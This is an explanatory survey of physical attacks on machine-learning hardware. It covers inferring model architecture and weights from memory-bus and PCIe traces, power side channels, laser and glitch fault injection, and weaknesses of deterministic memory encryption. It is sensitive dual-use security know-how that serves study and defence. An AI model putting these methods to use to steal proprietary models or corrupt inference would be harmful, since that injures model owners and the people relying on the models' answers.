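# Physical attacks on machine learning hardware: probing the memory bus and flipping bits with a laser

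## How machine learning hardware can be attacked physically

In a physical attack on machine learning hardware, the attacker can touch, open or get very near the machine that runs a trained model. The attacker can read signals inside and between its chips, which can expose the model's weights (the numbers set in training), its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or the data users give it. The attacker can also disturb a chip so that the model gives wrong answers. Most physical attacks happen during inference, when the trained model processes an input to produce an answer.

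Probing the memory bus and flipping bits with a laser both come from cryptography. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, trace deliberate faults to an attack on the RSA signature scheme, where one correct and one faulty signature were enough to forge a signature. Work on neural networks started much later. In 2017, Liu and colleagues calculated how altered parameters would affect a network, and in *DeepLaser* (2018), Breier and colleagues aimed a laser at a chip computing parts of one.

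### One image, two machines

An attacker's access to a model depends on where its data is stored and which wires that data crosses. A microcontroller, for example, is a small, cheap chip that contains both a processor and memory. When it classifies a photograph, it holds the image in SRAM, its working memory, and the model's weights in flash, which keeps its contents without power. *MicroNets* (Banbury, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) mapped a speech model on such a chip and found the weights and the description of the layers in flash, and the activations (the values passed from one layer to the next) in SRAM. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) lists the weights, layer graph and operator code as parts of a single binary, so the instructions are in flash too. The processor fetches an instruction and a weight from flash and a pixel from SRAM, multiplies the weight by the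 pixel, adds the product to a running sum, and writes the result back to SRAM. After the last layer, the highest score determines the label.

Weights can be stored in flash because inference never changes them. Flash is poorly suited to activations, which change with every image. *Design-Space Exploration of Distributed Neural Networks in Low-Power Wearable Nodes* (2025) reports that writing one 32-bit word to flash on a common chip takes 41 microseconds, during which the processor is halted, and that the flash lasts around ten thousand write cycles. A device that wrote its activations to flash once per frame would wear it out within hours.

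Microcontrollers typically have no external main memory, as Banbury and colleagues note, so this traffic stays on the chip. An attacker therefore has no exposed memory bus (the wires that carry addresses, commands and data between a processor and its memory chips) to probe and has to work on the chip itself.

On a server, the same photograph travels much further. It goes from main memory to the central processor over the memory bus, then to the graphics processor (GPU) over PCIe, the high-speed link for plug-in cards. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps: the machine copies the input into GPU memory, launches the computation there, and copies the result back. Weights, GPU instructions and commands follow the same route to the GPU. A server normally loads the weights once and reuses them for later images, so an attacker who starts recording after loading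 may miss them.

Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the processor. Weights and activations move between the two on wires that an attacker cannot reach without opening the package. If the model is split across several GPUs, data also crosses the links between them, which NVIDIA calls NVLink.

Encryption changes which of these wires are worth probing. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates and encrypts a program's memory to protect it from the machine's own operator. NVIDIA added a version to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied it on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The design treats PCIe as untrusted, so the CPU and GPU encrypt what they send over it, but code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory for the GPU to work on them.

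Sources disagree about whether the newer Blackwell generation encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 does, though no cloud provider then offered a B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights in HBM are plaintext on both generations, protected by access control, because encryption would slow every read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calls the weights "protected" in GPU memory, which fits either account. The dispute matters less for an attacker with a probe, who would have to open the package. Gu and colleagues report that the threat model excludes this because the attempt has a high chance of destroying the silicon. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) points out that without vendor protection, GPU memory holds everything in plaintext, and an attacker might cool it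 so that the contents survive a reset.

### Reading and disturbing

Bus probing is a passive attack, meaning that it only reads data. The attacker records the signals on a bus by physical contact and gets a memory trace, the time-ordered list of reads and writes with their addresses. If the traffic is unencrypted, the attacker also gets the data being read and written. Bus probing is well suited to the server, which has long exposed wires, but nearly useless against the microcontroller.

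Chips also leak information without anyone tapping a wire, because the current they draw and the electromagnetic field around them vary with the operation and the bits being handled. One simple clue is how long an operation takes. *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, gives average computation times for three activation functions, the non-linear steps inside a neuron: about 10 microseconds for ReLU, 163 for sigmoid and 208 for tanh. An attacker can therefore recognize ReLU at once from the length of its signal. The ranges for sigmoid and tanh overlap, so the attacker needs more samples to tell them apart.

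An attacker can recover a secret weight *w* statistically from the chip's power draw as it multiplies *w* by known inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, …. For each candidate weight *w*\*, the attacker counts the 1-bits in every product *x*ᵢ·*w*\*, because on many microcontrollers the power draw follows that number. The attacker then correlates these counts with the measured power draw. Given enough measurements, the true weight shows the highest correlation, and the attacker moves on to the next weight, neuron by neuron and layer by layer. The process can be slow. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe an attack called BarraCUDA on a small NVIDIA GPU board, which needed around 15 million recordings over ten days.

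An active attack, or fault injection, disturbs the chip on purpose. The methods differ mainly in how finely they aim:

- A voltage or clock glitch briefly upsets the chip's power supply or its timing signal. The attacker chooses the moment, but has little say over the place.
- An electromagnetic pulse from a probe held close to the package affects a region of the chip, without contact.
- A laser creates a current at a chosen spot inside the silicon. It can alter a single bit, but the attacker has to open the package first.

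The fault's effect depends on what it hits. If it hits an instruction, the processor may not execute that instruction (an instruction skip). If it hits a weight being read from flash memory, the processor calculates with a wrong number. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, stress that corrupting a weight this way doesn't alter the contents of flash, so inspecting the stored model later would reveal nothing wrong.

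Passive attacks usually threaten secrecy, while active attacks usually threaten correctness or stop the device from answering. The literature mostly fits this pattern. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier entries on physical faults in neural networks, of which 15 aim to cause wrong answers and two use faults to extract the model. A fault that can only turn a 0 into a 1 can reveal a bit's value. If the fault changes the output, the bit must have been 0, and if it never does, the bit was probably 1 already. Attackers can also combine passive and active methods, for instance by measuring the chip's leakage to time a pulse.

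### Where the attacker stands

People who certify smartcards have long scored attacks by what an attacker needs to carry them out. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) lists elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment. The Library's companion document for larger devices, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), adds a window of opportunity. Apart from skill and equipment, four questions define the attacker's position, and the answers differ greatly among three typical attackers.

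| | Owner of an edge device | Data-centre insider | Remote user |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close? | Holds the device and can open it | Reaches slots, cables and buses | Sends inputs over a network |
| For how long? | Indefinitely | Until somebody notices | As long as the account lasts |
| With what knowledge of the model? | Often none at first, but can study the hardware | Knows the machine, perhaps not the customer's model | Inputs and answers |
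| One device or many? | Can usually buy more copies | Must reach the machine that runs the model | Can repeat the attack on any service that accepts queries |

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank physical access as the most powerful of four attacker positions and remote software access as the weakest. Administrators who control the system software, and tenants who share the victim's machine and watch its performance counters, fall in between. The ranking is based on what each attacker could do, and gives little indication of which attackers would try.

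Attackers who copy a model and attackers who make it answer wrongly have different motives. Zhu and colleagues describe a customer who licenses a machine containing a private model and wants to stop paying the yearly fee. That customer has a reason to copy the model but no reason to make it answer wrongly. A wrong answer is more likely to benefit someone the device is judging, for example at a door or a checkpoint, who may have only minutes beside it.

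The last question in the table is more important than it seems. The smartcard rules score the discovery of an attack separately from its execution, because the attacker can discover it on their own copy of the device. Hommes and colleagues assume an attacker who buys a board with the same chip, learns how it reacts to faults, and only then approaches the victim. Extraction has an advantage over fault attacks here, because weights read from one device are valid for every device that carries the same model, while a transient fault spoils one computation on one chip and the attacker has to be present again to cause the next.

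### Attacks that look similar

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. In the notation of Dumont and colleagues, the attacker looks for the smallest change from *x* to *x′* such that *M*(*x′*) ≠ *M*(*x*), where *M* is the model. The hardware still works correctly. A fault attack instead disrupts the computation itself, and can leave the input unchanged. Batina and colleagues consider the fault attacker potentially stronger, because the disturbance can enter at any point in the computation.

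A fault can also change the input while the chip loads it, so the border is not quite sharp. Dumont and colleagues selected ten sensitive pixels in a picture of a horse and found 19 single-bit changes to them that each made a standard image model mislabel the picture. They calculated this in software, without using their laser.

A remote user can steal a model through query-based extraction, which involves sending it many inputs, collecting the answers, and training a substitute that behaves similarly. This requires no physical access to the hardware, but it usually produces only an imitation. A complete recording of unencrypted traffic on the memory bus, by contrast, can contain the weights themselves.

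In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses neighbouring rows of memory so often that bits flip in the row between them. The fault is physical, but the attacker needs only software on the machine, and possibly less. Banerjee and colleagues sketch an attack in which a malicious prompt exploits a bug in a software library, triggering repeated memory accesses that change the model's weights. In terms of the four questions, Rowhammer belongs with the software attacks. It also needs DRAM, the type of memory used in servers and phones, so it doesn't work on a microcontroller that has only flash and SRAM.

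### Emulation, simulation and measurement

Studies of these attacks rest on different kinds of evidence, and a reader who mixes them up will overrate the danger or underrate it. The difference is easiest to see for faults. For a single attempt that relies on one intended fault,

P(attack succeeds) = P(intended fault occurs) × P(wanted answer, given that fault).

Hommes and colleagues report the two factors separately. They calculate the fault success rate over all attempts, including those that only crash the chip, and the attack success rate over just the runs in which the intended fault occurred.

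Researchers can simulate a bit flip by changing a weight in a software copy of the model and running the test images again. This is a fair way to learn how fragile a model is, but it assumes that an attacker can cause the flip. Liu and colleagues assumed in 2017 that an attacker could set any parameter to any valid value, and *DeepLaser* noted a year later that physical feasibility remained an open question. Dumont and colleagues showed how much this assumption can leave out. On their microcontroller, the laser could turn a 0 into a 1 as the processor read from flash, but never a 1 into a 0.

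Some studies of memory probing also emulate the physical attack. Researchers use software that imitates or monitors the machine to record its memory accesses, then study what the record reveals about the model. Their results apply to anyone who obtains such a record, but don't establish whether anyone can. On a real PCIe link, Zhu and colleagues had to sort through millions of packets, many of them out of order, of which only 1% to 2% were useful.

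An experiment on a real chip shows that a result is possible on that chip under the conditions tested. Those conditions can favor the attacker. Hommes and colleagues programmed their board to signal the start of the operation they wanted to hit, whereas an attacker in the field would have to find that moment from the chip's leakage. Some studies also test only one step of an attack. In *DeepLaser*, the laser struck the code of single activation functions, so Dumont and colleagues list the work as both experiment and simulation. *DeepLaser* estimates that making a whole network give wrong answers 50% of the time could require faults in up to 40% of its neurons, but the laser was never used at that scale.

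## What memory traffic reveals about a model: studies with emulated probes

Encrypting the data on a memory bus normally leaves addresses and commands unencrypted, because the memory chip needs them to find the right location and to read or write it. *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about accelerators, which are chips built specially to run neural networks. Unless the designer adds a scheme that hides access patterns too, someone with a probe can still see the address and type of every access.

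Such a record is easier to interpret for a neural network than for many other programs, because the network goes through much the same steps for every input and its different kinds of data produce different patterns of reads and writes. Inference never changes the weights, so an address that the chip only reads probably holds a weight (or part of the input image), and an address that it writes first and reads later holds an activation.

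Those reads after writes also show how the layers connect. If layer 5 reads the addresses that layer 4 wrote, then layer 5 follows layer 4. If layer 7 reads what layers 4 and 6 wrote, the network has a shortcut past layers 5 and 6, as many image networks do. Because each layer's weights and activations normally occupy contiguous blocks of addresses, the attacker can find their sizes by counting the addresses.

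### Reconstructing one layer

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over its input. The input has a height, a width and a number of channels (a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue), and so does the output. With kernels *K* values wide and high, the layer has

weights = *K*² × input channels × output channels,

apart from one bias per output channel, a constant that the layer adds to each result.

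Suppose the chip stores one byte per value, and the attacker already knows from the previous layer that the input measures 56×56×64. While the layer runs, the chip reads 73,728 bytes that it never writes, and writes 401,408 bytes. The number of bytes written must equal the output's height times its width times its number of channels. An output of 56×56×128 fits, but so does 28×28×512.

The number of weights, 73,728, rules out one of the two options. Dividing it by 64 × 128 gives *K*² = 9, which is a 3×3 kernel. Dividing it by 64 × 512 gives *K*² = 2.25, which is impossible because the kernel would be 1.5 values wide.

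That still leaves some other shapes to exclude. Doubling the output's height and width, quartering its channels and doubling the kernel's width leaves both byte counts unchanged. If outputs and kernels are square, exactly four combinations fit:

| Output | Kernel | Padding needed at each edge | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56×128 | 3×3 | 1 | 231 million |
| 112×112×32 | 6×6 | 30.5 | 925 million |
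| 224×224×8 | 12×12 | 89.5 | 3.7 billion |
| 448×448×2 | 24×24 | 207.5 | 14.8 billion |

The padding column is calculated from the formula for a convolution's output height. If the kernel moves *S* values at a time and the layer adds *P* rows of zeros at each edge, the output height is (input height + 2*P* − *K*)/*S* + 1, rounded down. The table assumes *S* = 1. Only the first row gives a whole number for *P*, and the others would need implausibly large amounts of padding anyway. An attacker could also exclude them by timing the layer, because the 6×6 version takes four times as many multiplications as the 3×3 version.

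The memory traffic of a real layer can fit more than one design. AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, has 96 input channels and 614,400 weights in its second convolutional layer. Both a 5×5 kernel with 256 output channels and a 10×10 kernel with 64 would have that many weights. The real network uses the 5×5 kernel, followed by a pooling step that shrinks the output to 13×13×256 by keeping one value from each small patch. That makes 43,264 values, exactly as many as the 10×10 version would produce at 26×26×64 without pooling. The 5×5 version needs about 448 million multiplications and the 10×10 version about 415 million, so timing barely separates them and the attacker has to keep both as candidates.

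### Structure and weights from a custom accelerator

*Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) uses this kind of bookkeeping to attack custom accelerators. The attacker chooses the inputs, watches the accelerator's accesses to off-chip memory and times each layer. For AlexNet, this produced 24 possible structures, including both versions of the second layer. The attacker can then train each candidate for a few rounds and drop those with poor accuracy.

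Every ambiguous layer multiplies the number of candidates, but designers often repeat modules, which can keep the number small. SqueezeNet consists mostly of copies of one module, and if the attacker assumes that all copies have the same shape, only nine candidates remain. Without that assumption, testing all the candidates would take a lot of computation.

Hua and colleagues also inferred information about the weights by exploiting a feature meant to reduce memory traffic. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their activations contain many zeros. Some accelerators write only the non-zero values to memory. The amount of traffic then depends on the values, so an attacker can count the writes to work out how many outputs were zero.

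To see why this helps, consider an input image that is black except for one pixel of brightness *x*. Where a weight *w* multiplies that pixel, the layer computes *wx* + *b*, where *b* is the bias, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. If the bias is negative and the weight is positive, the attacker can raise *x* step by step until the result becomes positive and the chip writes one more value than before. At that point *wx* = −*b*, so *w* = −*b*/*x*. If this happens at *x* = 2, the weight is half the size of the bias, with the opposite sign. By repeating this with other pixels, the attacker can express the weights as multiples of the bias.

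The method doesn't recover the bias, so it doesn't give a full copy of the weights, though Liu, Zuzak and colleagues consider the search space greatly reduced. It also depends on zero-skipping, because an accelerator that writes every value, including zeros, produces the same amount of traffic for every image.

According to Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, Hua and colleagues measured their trace through an artificially introduced hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit added to a chip's design, so they had arranged their own access to the trace. Batina and colleagues also object that part of the attack needs the original training data, which an attacker may not have.

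### Reading a graphics processor like speech

A graphics processor is a harder target. The software between the network and the chip splits each layer into small programs, here called GPU routines. A single convolution can become more than ten routines, and NVIDIA's cuDNN library chooses at run time among seven ways to compute it. A typical network becomes a sequence of 65 to 1,500 routines, and the attacker can't directly see where one layer ends and the next begins.

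Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, took on this problem in work that later became known as DeepSniffer. Their attacker holds one edge device and wants to fool all the other devices that carry the same model. The attacker records two buses but sees no data on either. PCIe shows when each routine starts and ends, and how many bytes the machine copies to and from the GPU. The GPU's memory bus shows the time, address and type of each access. From this the attacker calculates six numbers for every routine:

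- how long it ran
- how many bytes it read
- how many bytes it wrote
- the ratio of reads to writes
- the ratio of its input to its output, taking the previous routine's writes as the input
- how far back in the sequence the routines lie whose results it reads

These numbers often aren't enough to identify which layer a routine belongs to. For instance, ReLU and batch normalization (a step that rescales activations) each output as much data as they take in. When Hu and colleagues classified routines using only such features, they got about 30% wrong.

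Their solution came from speech recognition. A listener who mishears a word can often work it out from the rest of the sentence, and sequences of layers also have something like a grammar. A fully connected layer (one in which every input feeds every output) rarely comes straight after a convolution, because two linear steps in a row are pointless, whereas a normalization or a ReLU often does. Hu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to go through the routines in order and estimate the probability of each layer type. A decoder then searches for the most probable whole sequence.

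They generated 8,500 random networks and ran them on an Nvidia K40, a GPU that was already old by 2019. They used 80% of these for training and the rest for validation, then tested on well-known image networks. To score a prediction, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the true sequence of layers, and divided by the length of that sequence. This error rate was 0.017 for VGG19, which has a simple chain of layers, 0.068 for ResNet152, 0.117 for Inception and 0.132 for NASNet, a network designed by automated search.

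Much of the method's accuracy seems to come from the grammar. Hu and colleagues compared their model, which uses context, with one that judged each routine by itself. On branching networks, the error rate rose from 0.18 to 0.5 for the model without context and from 0.065 to 0.104 for the model with it. This suggests that the method would do worse on a network whose designers had ignored the usual conventions, though the paper doesn't test one.

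Once the layers are labelled, the attacker uses reads after writes to find the connections between them, as described above. To estimate layer sizes, the attacker starts with the ReLU layers. More than 98% of a ReLU's reads miss the GPU's cache (the fast memory on the chip) and go over the bus, so the number of bytes read is very close to the true size of the activations. That size also applies to neighbouring layers, since one layer's output is the next one's input. For most layer types, the estimates were up to 98% accurate. They were less accurate for fully connected layers, which usually come at the end, where the activations are small enough to stay in the cache.

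Hu and colleagues applied the whole procedure to one network, ResNet18. The reconstruction missed one normalization and added a ReLU that wasn't there, but neither error affects any sizes. To derive dimensions from sizes, they had to assume plausible kernel widths and strides. The result was a set of closely related architectures, without weights.

They then used it to make targeted adversarial examples, which are images altered to get one particular wrong label. This is harder than causing any mistake. The attacker trains four substitute networks, alters an image until it fools them, and tries it on the victim. Hu and colleagues used 100 images from each of ten classes.

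| Architecture of the four substitutes | Success against ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| Mixed | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family | 43% |
| Extracted from the trace | 75.9% |

The paper's summary compares 75.9% with the range from 14.6% to 25.5%, which it describes as the result without knowledge of the architecture. The 43% is arguably the fairer baseline, because an attacker could reasonably guess that an image classifier of that time was some kind of ResNet. That guess alone gives between a third and a half of the improvement. The remaining 33 points are still a large gain, but they come from a single victim network.

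Hu and colleagues emulated the probe with nvprof, NVIDIA's profiling tool, and no one tapped a bus in any of this work. Programmers use nvprof to find out why their code is slow, and it runs on the same machine as the network, with the owner's permission. Throughout the paper, "bus snooped information" means the information that a bus probe would supply if it worked as well as the profiler.

### Other accelerators, compressed models and transformers

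Some edge accelerators consist of a grid of small processing elements that pass values directly to one another to avoid fetching them from memory again. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, found that this reuse leaks extra information, because the timing of the reads depends on the kernel's shape.

In their analysis of AlexNet's second layer, the 614,400 weight reads and 96 input channels allow nine combinations of kernel width and output channels, including the 5×5 and 10×10 kernels that Hua and colleagues couldn't separate. In the first cycle, this accelerator reads 40 weights and 10 inputs, so four rows of the grid are each working on ten weights. The design only loads complete kernel rows, which rules out widths of 4 and 8, since neither divides ten. In the second cycle, it fetches two new inputs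 and reuses the rest, which fixes the stride for each remaining candidate. The number of cycles before the pattern repeats gives an output width of 27. Only the 5×5 kernel with 256 output channels then gives a whole-number stride and sensible padding. The cycle-by-cycle analysis needs 27 of the more than 11 million cycles.

Weerasena and Mishra recovered a single, correct structure for each of four networks, LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, in all six accelerator configurations they tried. They compare this with the work of Hua and colleagues, which left 24 candidates for AlexNet and six for LeNet. The comparison slightly favors the newer attack, which needs counts from inside the chip, on the connections between the accelerator's internal buffer and its processing elements. Hua and colleagues used traffic between the accelerator and external memory. Reaching the internal connections requires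 a planted circuit or microprobing, which means placing extremely fine probes on the chip's wiring.

They did neither to a commercial product. Most of their results come from a simulator, but they also built two of the six configurations on a small programmable chip. They included recording circuits in that design, which they compare to the performance counters that earlier studies used to emulate snooping. Their attacker also has to know the accelerator's layout, how it assigns work to the grid and the size of the first input. That is a reasonable assumption for an open or standard design, but an attacker would have to reverse-engineer a proprietary accelerator before starting on the model.

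Developers often compress a model by removing weights close to zero and storing only the rest, so the number of bytes no longer depends only on the layer's shape. If this pruning removed 60% of the weights in the 3×3 layer from the worked example, the chip would read about 29,500 bytes, not counting those that record the remaining weights' positions. The same division would give *K*² = 3.6 instead of 9. *SparseLock* (2023) reports that the earlier attacks fail on such sparse networks for this reason, and that a newer attack called HuffDuff was designed to handle them.

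*NeuroPlug* (2024) explains that HuffDuff uses the edges of the image. Where part of the kernel hangs over the border, the accelerator performs fewer multiplications, and the size of the reduction depends on the size of the kernel. With one row of padding, a 3×3 kernel in the corner covers four real pixels out of nine, while a 5×5 kernel with two rows of padding covers nine out of 25. The attacker combines this effect with timing to work out the kernel's dimensions. Skipping zeros spoils the simple division used to infer structure, but the varying traffic it causes also allowed Hua and colleagues to infer the weights.

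All of these experiments used convolutional image networks. The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues still lists among its future directions possible threats to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Some of the arithmetic should carry over easily, because transformers consist largely of plain weight matrices. The number of weights in a fully connected layer is the number of inputs times the number of outputs, with no kernel width to guess. But none of these studies shows how well the labelling works on a transformer.

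More generally, research on stealing models from hardware is biased towards chips that execute one step at a time. In *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, Potluri and Koushanfar found that about 64% of the attacks and defences they reviewed concern such chips, although most real products use accelerators that compute in parallel. By that standard, the memory-trace studies chose more realistic targets than most.

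### From an emulated probe to a real one

Hu and colleagues tested only some of the errors that an actual probe could introduce. When they added random errors to the read and write volumes, the labelling error on their validation networks rose from 0.08 with 5% noise to 0.16 with 30%, so the method is fairly robust to miscounted bytes. But a probe could also lose part of the recording, including whole routines, or fail to align the PCIe recording with the memory recording, so that bytes are credited to the wrong routine. Zhu and colleagues had to filter and reorder their recording of a real PCIe link before they could use it, a step Hu and colleagues avoided by using a profiler.

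Caches are probably a bigger problem, because data that stays in the cache never reaches the bus. The size estimates work because almost all of a ReLU's reads missed the cache on a K40. Newer GPUs have much larger caches, and the 401,408 bytes from the worked example could easily stay in one until the next layer needs them. Software can also keep data off the bus. If a compiler merges a convolution and the ReLU after it into one routine, the ReLU no longer reads anything from memory, so the attacker lacks the measurement the estimate starts from. Hu and colleagues suggest that a compiler which rearranges the network's operations would make the attack harder.

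The system translates a program's addresses before they appear on the bus, and Hu and colleagues list this unknown mapping among the things that make GPUs difficult. It is less of an obstacle to finding connections, because as long as the mapping stays fixed, a location that the chip writes and later reads has the same bus address both times. Measuring individual blocks is harder, since neighbouring values may end up far apart. GPUs also spread their data over several memory chips, so a probe on one of them would catch only a share of the traffic. The rule that read-only data must be weights has exceptions on a GPU, where such data may also come from the library's scratch space.

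The attacker also has to know something about the software. Hu and colleagues say they assume no knowledge of the code that runs the model, but they trained their labelling model on the same GPU, framework and library version as the networks they tested it on. In their discussion, they acknowledge that the method learns how a particular set of software turns layers into routines. An attacker who owns an edge device might match this setup by buying the same hardware and guessing the software versions. If the manufacturer wrote its own routines, the attacker would have nothing to train on.

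Hu and colleagues call the physical step, bus snooping, "well understood, practical, and low-cost" and cite earlier work, including a tap on the original Xbox. Testing whether this holds for modern memory requires tapping real buses. The GPU they targeted had its memory chips outside its package, like many consumer and edge devices but unlike data-centre GPUs with HBM.

The emulated results apply more directly to an attacker who can run privileged software on the machine. Weerasena and Mishra mention that compromised firmware or a compromised operating system could read performance counters and collect much of the same information. Such an attacker doesn't need a probe and would use a tool similar to nvprof.

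## Reading real buses with analysers and interposers

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues presented the Hermes attack, which uses a protocol analyser to record the PCIe traffic between a computer's processor and its GPU. Engineers normally use this device to debug a link. Hu and colleagues had earlier emulated such recording with a profiler. The analyser captures the data as well as the addresses and sizes, so an attacker can try to recover the weights along with the architecture.

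### Why the weights crossed PCIe in plaintext

Zhu and colleagues assume that the model's vendor has protected both ends of the link. The computer has secure boot (which blocks altered system software), full disk encryption and a trusted execution environment, and no one else shares the GPU. These measures don't protect the weights as they cross the link. Ordinary GPUs at the time had no circuit for decrypting incoming traffic, so the processor had to send plaintext.

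NVIDIA has since added PCIe encryption to its data-centre GPUs as part of their confidential mode. According to *CloakLM*, such protection adds roughly 10–20% to latency, and most inference still runs without it. If so, many machines still send the kind of unencrypted PCIe traffic that Hermes exploited.

### Learning the GPU's commands

A PCIe recording is hard to interpret because NVIDIA doesn't publish the format of its GPU commands. Zhu and colleagues therefore began with an offline phase, using models they already knew. They repeatedly copied made-up data to the GPU and searched the recording for it to learn what a copy command looks like. They identified the command that launches a GPU routine in much the same way.

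The recording doesn't contain layer names either, because only the GPU routines cross the link. But different types of layer use different routines, and most developers take these from NVIDIA's standard library, so the same machine code appears in many models. Zhu and colleagues ran known models under nvprof, the profiler that Hu and colleagues used, and matched the routines in the profile with the code in the recording. They used these matches to build a database linking the code of each routine to a type of layer.

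The database also lists where a launch command holds settings such as the kernel width and the stride. Those positions differ slightly from one GPU to another, so the attacker has to prepare for the GPU the victim uses.

This preparation removes most of the guesswork from the emulated attack, because an attacker who has recorded the code can look up each layer's type instead of estimating it.

### Turning a recording into a model

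In the online phase, the victim model processes a single image while the analyser records. The GPU fetches commands and data by sending read requests, and the replies may come back out of order, some of them in several pieces. However, the requests leave in the correct order and each reply has the same tag as its request, so Zhu and colleagues' software can join the pieces and sort them to match the requests.

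Most packets are useless to the attacker. When a model for handwritten digits processed one image on one of the GPUs, the recording contained 1,077,756 packets after a first round of filtering. Only about 20,000 of them (2%) were useful. Many of the rest handle initialization and synchronization. Zhu and colleagues keep only the commands that copy data or launch a routine.

Unrelated packets can also appear in the middle of a command. A jump in the memory address often indicates them, but the system may also have spread one large block of weights over separate regions of memory. Their software searches a limited distance ahead for a packet that continues from the old address. If it finds one, it discards everything in between. Otherwise, it treats the jump as part of the block.

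Each launch command contains the addresses of the routine's inputs and outputs, so the attacker can use them to work out how the layers connect, as with a memory trace. The database supplies the type and settings of each layer.

To find the weights, the attacker works backwards. Suppose a convolution reads its weights from address Q in GPU memory. An earlier command copied the contents of P to Q, and a command before that brought a block of data over PCIe to P. That block holds the layer's weights. In larger models, the GPU may reuse P for another layer's weights, so the attacker has to pick the block that was at P when it was copied to Q.

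For very large blocks, the command leaves out the length, so Zhu and colleagues calculate it from the layer's settings. The emulated attacks used the same formula in reverse to get the kernel from the number of weights.

### What Hermes recovered

Zhu and colleagues tested three models on three consumer graphics cards, the NVIDIA GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. They then compared each copy with its original on 10,000 test images.

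| Victim model | Weights and biases | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copies | Reconstruction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5–11 minutes |
| VGG16 (small photographs) | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11–17 minutes |
| ResNet20 (small photographs) | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6–10 minutes |

The copies differ from the originals in two harmless ways. They lack dropout layers, which switch off random values during training and do nothing during inference, and they list some activation functions as separate layers.

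The 5 to 17 minutes cover only the processing of a finished recording, not the reverse engineering in the offline phase, which was probably most of the work, or the time needed to reach the machine and connect the analyser. But an attacker would have to do the offline work only once for each type of GPU and software library.

All three models are small. The analyser could store only 4 GB of traffic in each direction, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't record a larger version of VGG16 in full. That model takes up about 500 MB, but commands and other metadata pushed the traffic to the GPU slightly over the limit. They suggest using an analyser with 64 GB of memory, or recording the model a few layers at a time over several runs, but didn't demonstrate either. A language model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB before any metadata, so even the bigger analyser would need several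 recordings.

### If the weights were loaded earlier

Hermes depends on recording the weights as they enter the GPU, but *CloakLM* notes that language-model servers load them only when the service starts. An attacker who connects an analyser to an unencrypted link after the weights have loaded would still record the users' inputs, the answers and the launch commands, but not the weights.

An attacker might still recover some of the architecture, because the launch commands contain settings such as the kernel width. But the GPU also loads the routines' machine code over the link, and without that code the attacker can't look up the layer types in the database. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this situation.

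This obstacle may be smaller than it sounds. An attacker normally has to switch the machine off to fit a tap between a graphics card and its slot, and the weights must cross the link again when the machine restarts. The customer in Zhu and colleagues' scenario has the machine on their own premises and can easily restart it, but an insider at a data centre would have to explain the outage.

### Memory encryption and its weak point

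The PCIe link was readable because it was unencrypted. The memory bus is harder to read on servers with a trusted execution environment. As *YAVIN* (2026) explains, Intel and AMD put an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller that encrypts all data on its way to the memory chips, so someone who taps the bus records ciphertext.

Attackers can still learn something from the addresses. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) tapped a real memory bus and used the unencrypted addresses to break the confidentiality of protected programs. The 2025 attacks also exploit the encrypted data.

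Both companies use a method called AES-XTS, in which the ciphertext depends on three things:

ciphertext = *E*(key, address, value).

The formula includes the address so that the same value encrypts differently in different places, but nothing in the formula changes over time. The encryption is therefore deterministic. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out, identical data at the same physical address always gives the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same.

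In the toy example below, a protected program stores numbers at two addresses, A and B. Each two-character code stands for a 16-byte block of ciphertext.

| Write | Address | Value (hidden from the observer) | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext that changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 9F | 9F |
| 2 | A | 7 | 3C | B2 |
| 3 | B | 5 | 60 | 47 |
| 4 | A | 5 | 9F | E1 |
| 5 | A | 7 | 3C | 08 |

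With deterministic encryption, an observer can see that writes 1 and 4 stored the same value, but not which value. If the observer knows from the source code that the program always begins by writing 5 and then 7 to address A, they can work out that 9F means 5 and 3C means 7 at that address. This dictionary lets them read writes 4 and 5 without the key. Each address needs its own dictionary, since 5 becomes 60 at address B. In the last column no code repeats, so a dictionary would be useless.

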